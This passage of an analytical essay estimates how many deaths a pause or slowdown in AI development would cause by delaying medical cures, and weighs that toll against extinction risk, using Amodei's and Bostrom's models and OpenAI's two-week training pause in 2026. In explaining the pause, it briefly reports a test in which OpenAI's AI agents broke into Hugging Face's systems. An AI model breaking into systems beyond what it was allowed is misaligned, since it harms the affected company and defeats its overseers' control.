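| 2034 | 2034 | 4 years | 1 year | 25% |
| 2040 | 2040 | 10 years | 7 years | 70% |

The first three years of delay cause no deaths, but each year after that deprives patients of a full year of treatment. Deaths per year of delay can therefore differ greatly between a short pause and a long one, so scaling the toll of one to calculate the other is a mistake.

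Analysts rarely know which requirement for a cure will be met last. For a short delay in AI, the average share that reaches patients is the probability that AI is the last requirement. If that probability is 60%, a one-year delay in AI delays cures by 0.6 years on average, although the actual delay to patients would be either a year or almost nothing.

However, the case for a low pass-through is weaker if AI itself builds the missing trial capacity. Amodei expects other constraints to hold AI up at first, and AI to gradually find ways around them, for example by designing better trials or inventing laboratory tests that replace some trials. If trial capacity is ready three years after AI arrives, rather than in 2033 regardless, a year's delay in AI also delays the capacity by a year, and the pass-through is back to 100%. This applies to methods that only capable AI could invent, but not to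 a new law or a hospital building programme that is already under way.

Regulators could also end up with a queue. Suppose they can handle 100 AI-designed drugs in 2030, and that this capacity grows steadily to 400 a year in 2036 regardless of AI progress. If AI arrives a year late, the 100 places in 2030 go to other drugs. The first AI-designed drug is then a full year late, but one that would have come up for testing at the end of 2036 is only about three months late, because regulators can by then handle 100 drugs in a quarter of a year. If companies put their best drugs at the front of the queue, most of the loss still reaches patients, because those drugs are delayed the most.

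### Which AI slows down

The pass-through starts from the date of capable AI, and a pause of one year may delay that date by less than a year.

If only the leading company pauses for a year, and its nearest rival is three months behind, capable AI arrives about three months later, because the rival builds it instead. Rivals might also slow down once they face less competition, or speed up to take the lead. Amodei proposes three steps, and Anthropic has committed on its own only to the first, which gives outside evaluators access to its work. The later steps would limit the pace of progress across the industry and then the world, which could delay capable AI for everyone.

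His plan is to slow the pace, and he says explicitly that this does not mean halting training. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the danger. By the simple sum, that extra time would account for 64 to 127 million deaths at 2026 death rates. A slower pace also needs a different calculation from a pause, because the delay depends on how far away capable AI is. If it is four years away and progress slows by 20%, it will take five years, so treatments could reach patients up to a year later. If it is only one year away, the same slowdown adds three months.

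A company can also finish training a model and delay its release. Medical research may hardly slow down if biologists can use the model under supervision in the meantime, but if nobody can use it, the effect on patients is the same as if it had been trained later. Bostrom finds that for many of the settings in his models, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

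A pause aimed at large general systems would not affect all medical AI. It could exempt specialised models such as AlphaFold, which more than 3 million researchers use, according to Fortune, and its successors. But Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can do a biologist's whole job, and the general systems a pause would target are so far the most likely to do that. So it would be inconsistent to use his dates for the cures while assuming that specialised tools would deliver them on time during a pause.

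AI progress may make up lost time after a pause. While training is paused, chip factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas, so the next model can be larger and better than it would have been. If companies make up half of the time lost in a one-year pause, capable AI arrives six months late. They make up less if the pause also covers research or the building of data centres, or if investors leave. In the worst case, the pause does lasting damage to the field and the delay is longer than the pause itself.

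### OpenAI's two weeks

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause followed a test in July in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that the pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

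The simple sum charges those two weeks with 2.4 million deaths (63.6 million × 14 ÷ 365). For that to be right, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Capable AI was waiting for the training that OpenAI paused, and no other research could usefully go on in the meantime.
2. No other company would reach capable AI before OpenAI did, or soon enough afterwards to make up some of the two weeks.
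3. OpenAI never regains the time. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and outsiders can't tell whether it would otherwise have done so in August.
4. Every later step, from the first experiment to the last approval, starts exactly two weeks later because AI is two weeks later. No trial was going to wait for a hospital, a factory or a regulator's next meeting anyway.
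5. The treatments prevent every death, including deaths in wars and car crashes, and nobody would have found any of them without the AI.
6. Deaths stay at their 2026 level until the treatments arrive.

The sixth assumption makes the sum too low. If patients lose two weeks of treatment in 2035, when the UN expects 73.7 million deaths, the sum comes to 2.8 million deaths. The other five assumptions make the sum too high, and by much more.

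The table gives a number for each of those five. Only the last row of guesses has any support from data, because it uses the range for medicine that reverses ageing. The other rows illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the paused training was holding up capable AI | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that no other company makes up the time | 30% | 70% |
| Share of the two weeks that OpenAI never regains | 50% | 80% |
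| Chance that AI is the last thing the cures are waiting for | 50% | 90% |
| Share of deaths that the treatments prevent | 65% | 90% |
| Average toll | 60,000 | 1.0 million |

Each guess has to assume that the ones above it came true, or multiplying them gives the wrong answer. Even then, adding more rows can easily make the product tiny, so every row should describe a condition that could really fail and whose failure would keep the pause from affecting patients.

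The low result is an average over very different outcomes. Those guesses imply a better than 90% chance that the pause causes no extra deaths and a 7.5% chance that it causes about 800,000. It could therefore be true both that a two-week pause almost certainly did no harm to patients and that its average death toll was in the tens of thousands.

If the whole world paused for a year, no rival could fill the gap, so the second row of this table would rise to nearly 100%. A year would also outlast many of the smaller hold-ups that might absorb a two-week delay. Dividing the deaths from such a pause by 26 would therefore greatly overstate the deaths from OpenAI's two-week pause.

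## What medicine would achieve without faster AI

Medicine would keep improving even if AI were delayed, so the deaths attributed to the delay shouldn't include those that this improvement would prevent. Suppose a man would die of heart failure in 2045 with today's treatments, but ordinary research produces a drug in 2042 that saves him. He survives whether capable AI arrives on time or a year late, so he shouldn't be counted.

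If AI progress runs a year behind, a biologist in 2032 still has the AI she would otherwise have had in 2031. Comparing a world that has capable AI with one stuck at the medicine of 2026 therefore overstates the deaths caused by a delay. How much it overstates them depends on how fast death rates would fall without faster AI.

### How fast death rates are falling

The world's age-standardised death rate fell by about 1.5% a year between 1950 and 2023, based on figures in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates*. The improvement was much greater for the young than for the old. Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues (2025) break it down by age in *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health*, ending in 2019 to exclude the pandemic.

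| Age | Fall in death rate, 1970–2019 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | nearly 80% | about 3% |
| 15–49 | 53% | 1.5% |
| 50–69 | 48% | 1.3% |
| 70 and over | 32% | 0.8% |

The death rate for people aged 70 and over fell by 0.8% a year in both the 2000s and the 2010s. Most of the deaths that people hope AI will prevent are in old age, so 0.8% is a better guide than 1.5%. Even that rate of improvement isn't guaranteed, because in the 2010s progress at ages 50 to 69 slowed in every region except sub-Saharan Africa, and death rates between ages 15 and 69 rose in the United States.

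Death rates from cancer have fallen about as fast as death rates in old age generally. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* reports that the age-standardised cancer death rate fell by 23.9% between 1990 and 2023, which is about 0.8% a year. The number of cancer deaths still rose by 74.3%, and in lower-middle-income countries even the age-standardised rate rose, by 16.6%. For heart disease, Chang and colleagues find that the age-standardised death rate from clogged arteries fell between 2000 and 2019. Diabetes was the only one of their 15 priority conditions to get worse.

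Child deaths have fallen fastest. According to UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), the death rate under the age of five has dropped by about 60% since 1990. That is an average of 2.7% a year. But UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that the pace has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. The yearly number of deaths has barely changed recently. Arab News' *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (2026) gives 4.9 million for 2022, 4.8 million for 2023 and 4.9 million for 2024. UN IGME projects another 27.3 million deaths between 2025 and 2030 if the current pace continues.

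### What the UN projections already include

The UN's projection of 91.9 million deaths in 2050 already accounts for an expected fall in death rates at each age. Chang and colleagues separate this improvement from the effect of ageing. To calculate the effect of ageing, they multiply the change in each single-year age group's share of the population by the group's average death rate, then add up the results. To calculate the effect of better health, they multiply the change in each group's death rate by its average share of the population and add those up. On the UN's figures, better health lowers the crude death rate between now and 2050, but ageing raises it by more.

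The UN expects life expectancy to rise by 4.1 years between 2024 and 2054. Under the Gompertz rule, each extra year requires death rates to fall by 8 or 9%, so the forecast roughly implies a 30% fall over three decades, or slightly more than 1% a year. The rule describes adults, so the true figure for the old could be a bit lower. Without that fall in death rates, the population the UN expects in 2050 would have roughly 120 million deaths that year.

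The UN's projections of deaths already include a fall in death rates of about 1% a year from ordinary medical progress, so subtracting another 1% a year for that progress counts it twice. Someone who expects death rates to fall by 2% a year should subtract only the progress beyond what the UN assumes, which is about 1% a year.

### The subtraction in numbers

In the earlier example of a slow rollout, with 62 million baseline deaths a year and 80% of them preventable, a one-year delay had a toll of 49.6 million deaths. If the same twenty-year rollout started after year 15 and finished in year 35, the toll would be the same as long as baseline deaths stayed constant.

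If other progress cuts baseline deaths by 2% a year from the start, the delayed world is still 5 percentage points behind in coverage, but each point prevents fewer deaths. The extra deaths in any year are that year's baseline deaths × 80% × 5%.

| Year | Baseline deaths | Extra deaths from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44.9 million | 1.80 million |
| 20 | 41.4 million | 1.66 million |
| 25 | 37.4 million | 1.50 million |
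| 30 | 33.8 million | 1.35 million |
| 35 | 30.6 million | 1.22 million |

Over all twenty years, the extra deaths come to about 30 million instead of 49.6 million. Multiplying the baseline halfway through the rollout, about 37 million, by 80% is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer.

Even 30 million may be too high, because the preventable share would probably fall below 80%. Ordinary medicine mostly prevents deaths that AI-derived treatments would also prevent, and does little about the other 20%, such as murders and car crashes. If those stay at 12.4 million a year and the whole decline is in the remaining deaths, the preventable share falls to about two thirds by year 25, and the toll drops to 25 million.

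The UN instead projects that annual deaths will grow by roughly 1.5% a year, from about 62 million in 2023 to about 90 million in 2048 (year 25). Under this projection, the same delay would cause about 73 million extra deaths, or slightly fewer if growth in deaths slows after 2050.

| Baseline deaths, starting at 62 million | In year 25 | Toll of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 2% a year | 37 million | 30 million |
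| Stay the same | 62 million | 50 million |
| Follow the UN, with death rates falling 1% a year faster | 70 million | 56 million |
| Follow the UN (about +1.5% a year) | 90 million | 73 million |

A writer who expects death rates to fall by 2% a year, and wrongly applies that full decline to the UN's figures, gets 43 million instead of the 56 million in the third row.

In the first row, total deaths fall by 2% a year. Because the population is growing and ageing, death rates at each age would have to fall by 4 to 5% a year, more than five times the recent pace for people over 70. Deaths also can't stay near 62 million for long. According to Statistics Times, between 130 and 140 million people will be born each year in the coming decades, and unless lives keep getting longer, they will eventually die at about the same rate. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* projects that the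 world's population will peak in the mid-2080s, at around 10.3 billion.

Critics are right that medicine would have improved anyway, but accounting for this changes the estimate less than it might seem. If medicine improves at roughly its recent pace, ageing adds more deaths than medicine prevents, and the toll ends up above the flat estimate of 50 million. The toll falls to 30 million only if medicine speeds up greatly without the delayed AI.

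### When human researchers would find the same cure

Steady percentages describe a single cure poorly, because human researchers either find it or don't. Suppose a treatment would prevent 10 million deaths a year once it exists, and that capable AI would produce it in 2040, while human researchers without that AI would produce it in 2055.

| Delay in AI | Years without the cure | Deaths from the delay |
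|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 10 million |
| 10 years | 10 | 100 million |
| 20 years | 15 | 150 million |
| For ever | 15 | 150 million |

Human research does not change the number of deaths from a one-year delay, because it would not produce the cure by 2041 anyway. It does reduce the number of deaths from a very long delay. In this example, multiplying the deaths from a one-year delay by fifty would give 500 million deaths for a fifty-year ban, more than three times the correct number.

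If human researchers would have cured a disease by 2038, before AI did, a delay in AI causes no additional deaths from that disease. An estimate should therefore use two dates for each disease, one for a cure by human researchers and one for a cure by AI. Nobody has reliable dates for either, but a writer who says that human research would never cure ageing, or would cure it by 2050, is making a large assumption and should state it explicitly.

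### What continues during a slowdown

If training paused, people could still use the models that already exist. Scientists take years to learn what a new tool is good for, so the benefit from today's models would probably keep growing for some time after training stopped. The UN's projection is unlikely to include much of this benefit. If existing AI made death rates fall by an extra half a percentage point a year, the toll in the UN case would drop from 73 million to about 64 million. A stricter pause that also stopped people from running the most capable models would reduce the benefit.

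Specialised biological AI might also continue, depending on what the rules stop, though a general system may turn out to be what automates medical research. Specialised systems can still be dangerous, since a model that handled viral genomes as well as chatbots handle English could help someone engineer a pandemic virus.

Human medical research would continue in almost any slowdown, but its recent progress has been slow. One more year of progress at 0.8 to 1.5% prevents 500,000 to 900,000 of the 62 million deaths each year. The treatments in the example would prevent 49.6 million a year. No plausible increase in ordinary medical research would make up for losing a year of those treatments if AI could deliver them, but ordinary research would matter a great deal by comparison if AI could deliver only a few per cent of that benefit.

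### Bostrom on falling mortality

Bostrom considers how death rates might change around the time AGI becomes possible but before it is fully deployed. He doubts that near-AGI systems would cut deaths quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then time to spread worldwide. Benefits outside medicine wouldn't help much either, because most deaths now come from ageing and disease. The same systems might also spread the ability to make biological weapons, or intensify rivalry between countries enough to cause a war. He thinks a sudden change in mortality at that point is more likely to be a rise than a fall, which is one of his reasons for keeping any pause short.

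His point about trials is good, but it also applies to AGI. In his models, the risk of death drops to 0.07% a year at the moment of a successful launch, with no trials or rollout. Superintelligence might get around those obstacles, but if that took ten years, the benefits would arrive later than his models assume.

Bostrom makes an exception for an effective treatment against ageing, which could come from earlier AI, from a specialised use of AGI that doesn't require full deployment, or from medical research that doesn't use AI. He finds this more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. With such a treatment, fewer people would die during each year of waiting, so the best date for launching AGI would be later, possibly much later. This would apply even before the treatment existed, once people could be confident that it was coming, because they could already expect to live longer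 and so could wait longer for AGI.

In his example, the rate of age-related decline drops by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for safer AI would then carry the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now (5 years at the full risk plus 45 years at a tenth of it). He assumes that today's risk is a constant 2.5% a year, so about 21% of people would die during the fifty years, compared with 71% without the drop.

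This works only if the *risk of death* falls by 90%. Slowing ageing alone would leave the very old with their present high risk, and few would survive another fifty years unless the treatment also reversed ageing.

Bostrom's simplest timing model gives a sense of how much the pause lengthens. It is worth waiting for as long as a year of safety work gains more than the year's deaths cost, and the best moment to launch comes when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

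(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before AGI, m₁ is the yearly risk afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 20% today and shrinks by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. With m₀ at 2.5%, the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe falls to 18.6%, after about eight months. If medicine has halved m₀ to 1.25%, the best time is when the chance falls to 10%, after about six and a half years.

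The effect is weaker in Bostrom's more detailed model. When he lets mortality fall to 0.07%, the level he expects AGI itself to bring, as soon as AGI becomes available, the best pause gets longer, "but not dramatically so". One reason is that the model puts most of the safety gains into the first year or so of the pause, so waiting longer adds little safety. The other is that Bostrom counts each future year of life as worth 3% less than the one before, so waiting has a downside even when nobody dies. Halving this discount to 1.5% leads to longer pauses, especially where the initial danger is very high. If mortality instead doubles to 5% a year, the best pause becomes somewhat shorter.

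He thinks that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be best to launch AGI without an extremely long wait, provided that AGI made life much better, safety kept improving, and people cared less about the distant future than the near future.

### Could narrower tools deliver most of the gain?

Some opponents of superintelligence say the sick don't need it. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, agrees that delaying superintelligence would lead to deaths if it were safe. But he thinks superintelligence would kill "exactly the same people", so the sick have a better chance if humanity backs off. He argues that research into gene therapy and cancer vaccines can continue without superintelligence and that narrow AI can speed it up. He also recommends brain preservation for those who would die too soon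 to benefit.

His conclusion about the sick leans on his belief that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. The claim about narrow tools doesn't, and someone who puts the danger at 5% could accept it too. It also fits easily into the sum. If narrow tools would prevent some of the deaths on the same schedule, only the remainder depends on capable AI:

toll = baseline deaths × (share preventable with capable AI − share preventable with narrow tools) × years of delay

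Assuming 62 million deaths a year, 80% of them preventable by capable AI, a one-year delay causes 18.6 million deaths if narrow tools could prevent 50%, and 43.4 million if they could prevent only 10%. Yudkowsky gives no percentage for narrow tools. He says only that the new approaches "hold enormous promise", which is compatible with either 10% or 50%.

The case for a low share is that the largest numbers depend on reversing ageing, which nobody knows how to do. Tools that predict protein shapes or pick molecules can't by themselves show which of the body's processes to repair. The case for a high share is that human scientists can work that out, even if slowly, and that many diseases might be treatable with better drugs without any theory of ageing.

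Trial results would be some of the best evidence on whether narrow AI can help with the hard part of medicine. About a third of drugs now get through Phase 2. If drugs developed with specialised AI tools passed at twice that rate, it would be a strong sign that narrow AI can help. Faster discovery with the usual failure rate would be much weaker evidence.

It would also help to compare laboratories that use only specialised models with laboratories that also use the best general systems, given similar problems and budgets. If the laboratories with general systems didn't reach human trials sooner or develop more effective drugs, slowing general AI would do patients little harm for now. The comparison still wouldn't show what a far more capable system could do.

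Death rates will be the last measure to change. Chang and colleagues note that a fall of 2.3% a year halves mortality in thirty years, and a fall of 3.5% halves it in twenty. If the annual decline in mortality for people over 70 rose from 0.8% to either figure before capable AI existed, the argument for narrower tools would be very strong. But a drug discovered this year may not reach patients until the mid-2030s, so anyone deciding about a slowdown soon will have to do so without that evidence.

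## Counting deaths or counting years of life

So far the toll has been a number of deaths. A drug that keeps a 75-year-old alive for ten more years prevents one death, and so does a treatment that makes her young again. Anyone who thinks the treatment is worth more has to count years of life instead.

Counting deaths also has a technical fault. Rabl (2011) points out that air pollution doesn't change the total number of deaths, because each person dies exactly once. Pollution only makes deaths happen earlier. Medicine delays deaths, so the number it averts depends on when the counting stops. Suppose 1,000 people would die today, and a drug gives each of them exactly ten more years. A count that stops after five years shows 1,000 deaths averted, while a count that stops after twenty years shows none.

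| Counting stops after | Deaths averted | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 years | 0 | 10,000 |
| 50 years | 0 | 10,000 |

After twenty years, the number of deaths averted is back to zero. The number of years gained also depends on when we stop counting, but only until all 1,000 people have died. After that, it stays at 10,000.

### How many years each death costs

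The first case is medicine that cures diseases but does not slow ageing. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* puts the years of life lost worldwide in 2023 at 1.81 billion. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* gives 60.1 million deaths for that year, which makes an average of 30 years of life lost per death.

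The average number of years lost per death is probably too high for this purpose. It is based on a reference table of how long people could live, which gives a 20-year-old about 69 more years and an 80-year-old about 13, according to *Covid-19 related excess mortality*. Few people live that long, even in healthy countries. The average also includes 4.67 million children under five, who lose nearly 90 years each. Without them, it drops to about 25 years.

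*Years of Life Lost to COVID‐19 and Related Mortality Indicators* warns that a total of years of life lost can never be zero, because anyone who dies, at any age, could have lived longer. An estimate of the toll of delay can avoid this problem by comparing how long people live if treatments arrive on time with how long they live if treatments arrive late, since the difference is zero if the treatments do nothing. The American life tables come closer to this comparison, and they imply a gain of about 13 years for each person saved from heart disease.

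For medicine that ends ageing, the earlier estimate of 36.5 billion QALYs for a single year assumed 1,000 years per person, and Bostrom assumes 1,400. The table shows each of the four figures multiplied by 62 million deaths, the UN's total for 2023, and then divided by the 8.1 billion people alive.

| What the medicine does | Years lost per death | Life-years lost to a one-year delay | Average loss per living person |
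|---|---|---|---|
| Cures disease (heart disease figure) | 13 | 0.8 billion | 5 weeks |
| Cures disease (world average) | 30 | 1.9 billion | 12 weeks |
| Ends ageing, yearly risk of death 0.1% | 1,000 | 62 billion | 7.7 years |
| Ends ageing, yearly risk of death 0.07% | 1,400 | 87 billion | 10.7 years |

The number of deaths is the same in every row, but the life-years differ by a factor of just over a hundred. (The last two rows are slightly too high, because some of the 62 million would die in accidents even if nobody aged. Leaving those people out lowers 87 billion to about 79 billion.)

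Even if such medicine is feasible, nobody knows to within a few centuries how long people would live. Bostrom's range for the yearly risk of death, 0.05 to 0.08%, corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,250 to 2,000 years. The toll for 62 million deaths is then 78 to 124 billion life-years, depending on the rates of fatal accidents and murders centuries from now.

Bostrom's timing model gives a loss per person of 34 years instead of 10.7. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number.

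### Postponing an extinction that happens anyway

The late-2025 calculation that a ten-year pause would cause 200 million extra deaths drew an objection. If the pause did nothing for safety and AGI killed everyone when it arrived, in year 40 without the pause or year 50 with it, the pause would give eight billion people up to ten more years each. But by the calculation's method, the pause would cause 600 million extra deaths and have no benefit, making the earlier extinction the better outcome.

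The mistake shows up when we track the eight billion people alive in year 40, all of whom die with or without the pause. Without the pause, they die that year. With it, 600 million of them die of ordinary causes over the next ten years and the other 7.4 billion die in year 50.

The extra 600 million are people born during the pause. The calculation assumes a constant population of eight billion, which requires a birth for every death, and those children die in year 50 along with everyone else. If the world had ended in year 40, they would never have been born. The method counts their deaths against the pause but doesn't count their lives, or the extra ten years that everyone else had, in its favor.

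Realistic birth numbers make the result worse. Between 130 and 140 million people are born each year, so postponing extinction by ten years would add 1.3 to 1.4 billion deaths. A count of all deaths until humanity is extinct covers everyone ever born, so the surest way to keep it low is to have fewer children.

Counting years gives a sensible answer. The 7.4 billion people who live through the pause gain ten years each, or 74 billion life-years. The 600 million who die during it gain about five years on average, which adds 3 billion. The children born during the pause live another 3 billion years between them, so the total is 80 billion.

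This does not change the original calculation very much, because it was based on the pause cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. Of the 600 million people who die during the pause, 10% would have died anyway when AGI arrived, so the pause causes 540 million extra deaths. It also saves 5% of the 7.4 billion who live through it, or 370 million. The net loss is 170 million people instead of 200 million.

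In general, the error equals the deaths during the pause multiplied by the risk that remains after it. With 600 million deaths during the pause, a remaining risk of 5% gives an error of 30 million, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The error rises to the full 600 million at a remaining risk of 100%, so someone who thinks AGI would almost certainly kill everyone can't use this kind of death count.

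### Whether distant years count for less

All the totals above count a year of life in the year 3000 the same as a year now. Bostrom also tries discounting later years at 1.5%, 3% or 5% a year. These rates represent pure time preference, meaning that people care less about a year the further away it is. The mortality hazard already accounts for the chance that they won't live to see it, so raising the discount rate to allow for that would count it twice.

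If the hazard and the discount rate are both constant, they add together:

value of remaining life = 1 ÷ (mortality hazard + discount rate)

At a 3% discount rate, a remaining life of 1,400 years is worth 1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33 years. The next table compares this with an ordinary remaining life of 30 years, discounted the same way.

| Discount rate | Value of 1,400 years | Value of 30 years | Ratio |
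|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 30 | 47 |
| 1.5% | 64 | 24 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 33 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 16 | 1.3 |

A discount rate of 3% cuts the toll from 87 billion life-years to about 2 billion. It also makes the length of life after the cure nearly irrelevant, since 1,000 years and 1,400 years both count as between 32 and 33 discounted years. The largest toll is then about three times the smallest, instead of a hundred times.

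The choice of discount rate matters more than almost any assumption about the medicine, and any particular rate is hard to defend. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for 5% of a year today, although the person living it would presumably enjoy it just as much. Bostrom says that decision-makers often discount their own future years and shows how his results change if they do, but he doesn't argue that people ought to.

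Discounting has a different effect if AI would also make life better. In some of Bostrom's models, life after AGI is twice as good, so each year counts as two QALYs. At a 3% discount rate, a person who dies during the delay then loses about 65 QALYs, and 62 million deaths amount to a loss of about 4 billion QALYs. But the roughly eight billion people who survive the delay also lose one QALY each, because they spend one more year at the old quality of life. Their combined loss is about twice the loss from the deaths.

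Strictly, those eight billion QALYs aren't part of the toll of delay, which covers only people who die, so a writer who includes them should list them separately. They also explain an odd result in Bostrom's paper. Impatient people prefer to launch AGI later if it only makes life longer, because they care little about the distant centuries they would gain, but sooner if it also makes life much better, because they want the improvement now.

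### Whether a very long life is worth proportionally more

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom notes that many would still refuse if they were also offered $10,000. This suggests that people with forty years left value another forty less than the first, even if they don't discount years simply because they come later.

He models this with an economics formula called constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which doubling the length of a life always multiplies its value by the same factor, which is less than two. In his main version, x years are worth x^0.74. Doubling a life then makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so a person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet at a 60% chance of winning. A 1,400-year life is worth 14 times as much as a 40-year life, though it is 35 times as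 long.

The exponent comes from health economics, where estimates usually fall between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom applies it after discounting. Applied to undiscounted years, it cuts the ratio of 1,400 years to 30 years from 47 to 17. This lowers the toll of delay relative to ordinary medicine, but even a 1.5% discount rate lowers it much more.

The formula may still overvalue very long lives. One commenter on the 1,000-QALY estimate thought people would often prefer a certain life of 80 years to a 10% chance of living to 10,000 and a 90% chance of dying at 20. With an exponent of 0.74 and no discounting, the gamble is worth more than four times as much to a 20-year-old as 60 more years for certain. She would turn it down only if the exponent were below about 0.45. The commenter had no survey to support this, but many people would surely turn the gamble down. The published exponents presumably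 describe how people feel about ordinary lifespans, and people aren't used to comparing 1,000 years with 10,000.

### Whether a life can be complete

Some people think that a life has a natural length. In one version, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about seventy is bad, but living well past that age adds little. On this view, a man who dies at 62 loses eight years that matter, whether the cure would have given him another 20 years or another 1,400, and a woman who dies at 80 loses almost nothing. Counting this way makes the toll much smaller, and much of what remains comes from the deaths of children and young adults, many of whom die of things that existing medicine could have prevented.

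The "fair innings" argument in bioethics, which Bostrom traces to John Harris and Alan Williams, is mainly about fairness. It holds that someone who dies young misses years that most people get, so doctors should give that person priority over someone who has already had them. The argument also gives less weight to deaths in old age, which make up a large part of the toll. But it sets no fixed limit on a fair lifespan, which would presumably be 500 years if people normally lived that long.

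Bostrom rejects the idea that a long life is a full cup. He thinks it appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, but these need not follow if medicine restored youth. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and those still alive a year later would give up even less. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

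That is good evidence against the idea that life is worth little after 70, but we can't infer from it what life would be like at 700, when boredom might be a problem.

Weighting people by how badly off they are can also raise the toll. The extra weight goes to the old if the worst off are those with the fewest years left, and to the young if the worst off are those who have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom argues against the second version with an example in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less so far.

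### People born during the delay

If AI-derived treatments would have arrived in 2045, some of the people who would die because of a delay have not been born yet. It is unclear whether the person-affecting view includes them, because a change as large as the arrival of AI would affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. A strict reading of the view might exclude everyone not yet born.

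Children under five account for about 8% of deaths. Leaving them out lowers the toll in years of life by about 8% if everyone saved would live another 1,400 years, but by 23% if people would live only an ordinary lifespan, because a baby then loses many more years than an old person does.

If AI is dangerous, a pause also gives years of life to children born during it. When extinction was assumed to be certain, the ten-year pause gave 77 billion years of life to people alive at its start and 3 billion to children born during it. The person-affecting view leaves out the 3 billion, which makes little difference for a ten-year pause but would make a large difference for a two-hundred-year one.

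Another commenter on the 2025 calculation said that future people do count, and that the survival of civilisation counts beyond the people in it. This view adds everyone who might ever live to what is weighed against the deaths from a year's delay, but it doesn't change the number of those deaths.

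## Weighing the toll against the risk of catastrophe

A delay deprives patients of cures only if AI would have produced cures instead of a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe therefore lowers the expected toll of delay, even if waiting has no benefit. Waiting may also make a catastrophe less likely, and that benefit should be weighed against the toll.

### If the same people would die either way

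Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the people it was meant to save. If they are right, faster AI would not have saved someone who dies of cancer during the delay. They also reject the idea that the only options are AI now or never, since people could take the time to build it properly.

The strength of this reply depends on the probability of extinction. If capable AI has a probability p of killing everyone, the expected toll of a year's delay is the original toll times (1 − p). Starting from 62 million deaths, a 10% risk leaves 56 million, a 50% risk leaves 31 million and a 95% risk leaves about 3 million. The reply therefore nearly eliminates the toll for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky but only slightly reduces it for someone who thinks the risk is 10%.

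### The break-even for one year

Sixty-two million deaths are 0.77% of the 8.1 billion people alive in 2023. If a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 81 million lives on average, more than the 62 million lost to the delay. Counting only deaths, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than 0.77 percentage points, a threshold equal to the crude death rate.

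A more exact version leaves out the people who die during the delay but whom AI would have killed anyway:

break-even cut in risk = 0.77 points × (1 − risk that remains after the delay)

With a remaining risk of 10% the break-even is 0.69 points, and with 50% it is 0.38.

The break-even point also depends on the medical benefits assumed. The next table applies the ranges for a one-year delay to the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026 and omits the small correction for remaining risk.

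| What the medicine does | Extra deaths from a one-year delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents every death | 63.6 million | 0.77 points |
| Reverses ageing | 41–57 million | 0.5–0.7 points |
| Halts ageing, counting ten years | 16–32 million | 0.2–0.4 points |
| Cures cancer or heart disease alone | 10–19 million | 0.1–0.2 points |

Counting years of life instead of deaths can lower the break-even extinction risk further. If medicine cures diseases without slowing ageing, someone who dies during the delay loses about 13 years, while someone killed in an extinction loses about 40 on average. Avoiding even 62 million deaths would then justify an extinction risk of only about 0.25 percentage points. If everyone who reaches the cure lives another 1,400 years, both lose about the same number of years, and the break-even risk returns to roughly 0.77 percentage points.

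These are percentage points, whereas people often talk about safety work reducing the risk by some fraction. Suppose each year of work removes a tenth of the risk. A 20% risk then drops by two points in the first year, so waiting is easily worthwhile. A 2% risk drops by only 0.2 points, and waiting isn't worthwhile if the medicine reverses ageing. At that pace of progress, and with medicine that prevents every death, waiting is better on a plain count of deaths until the risk has fallen to about 7%.

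### How much risk is worth taking at all

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400 years if all goes well and none if it doesn't. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life now, it goes back up to 67%.

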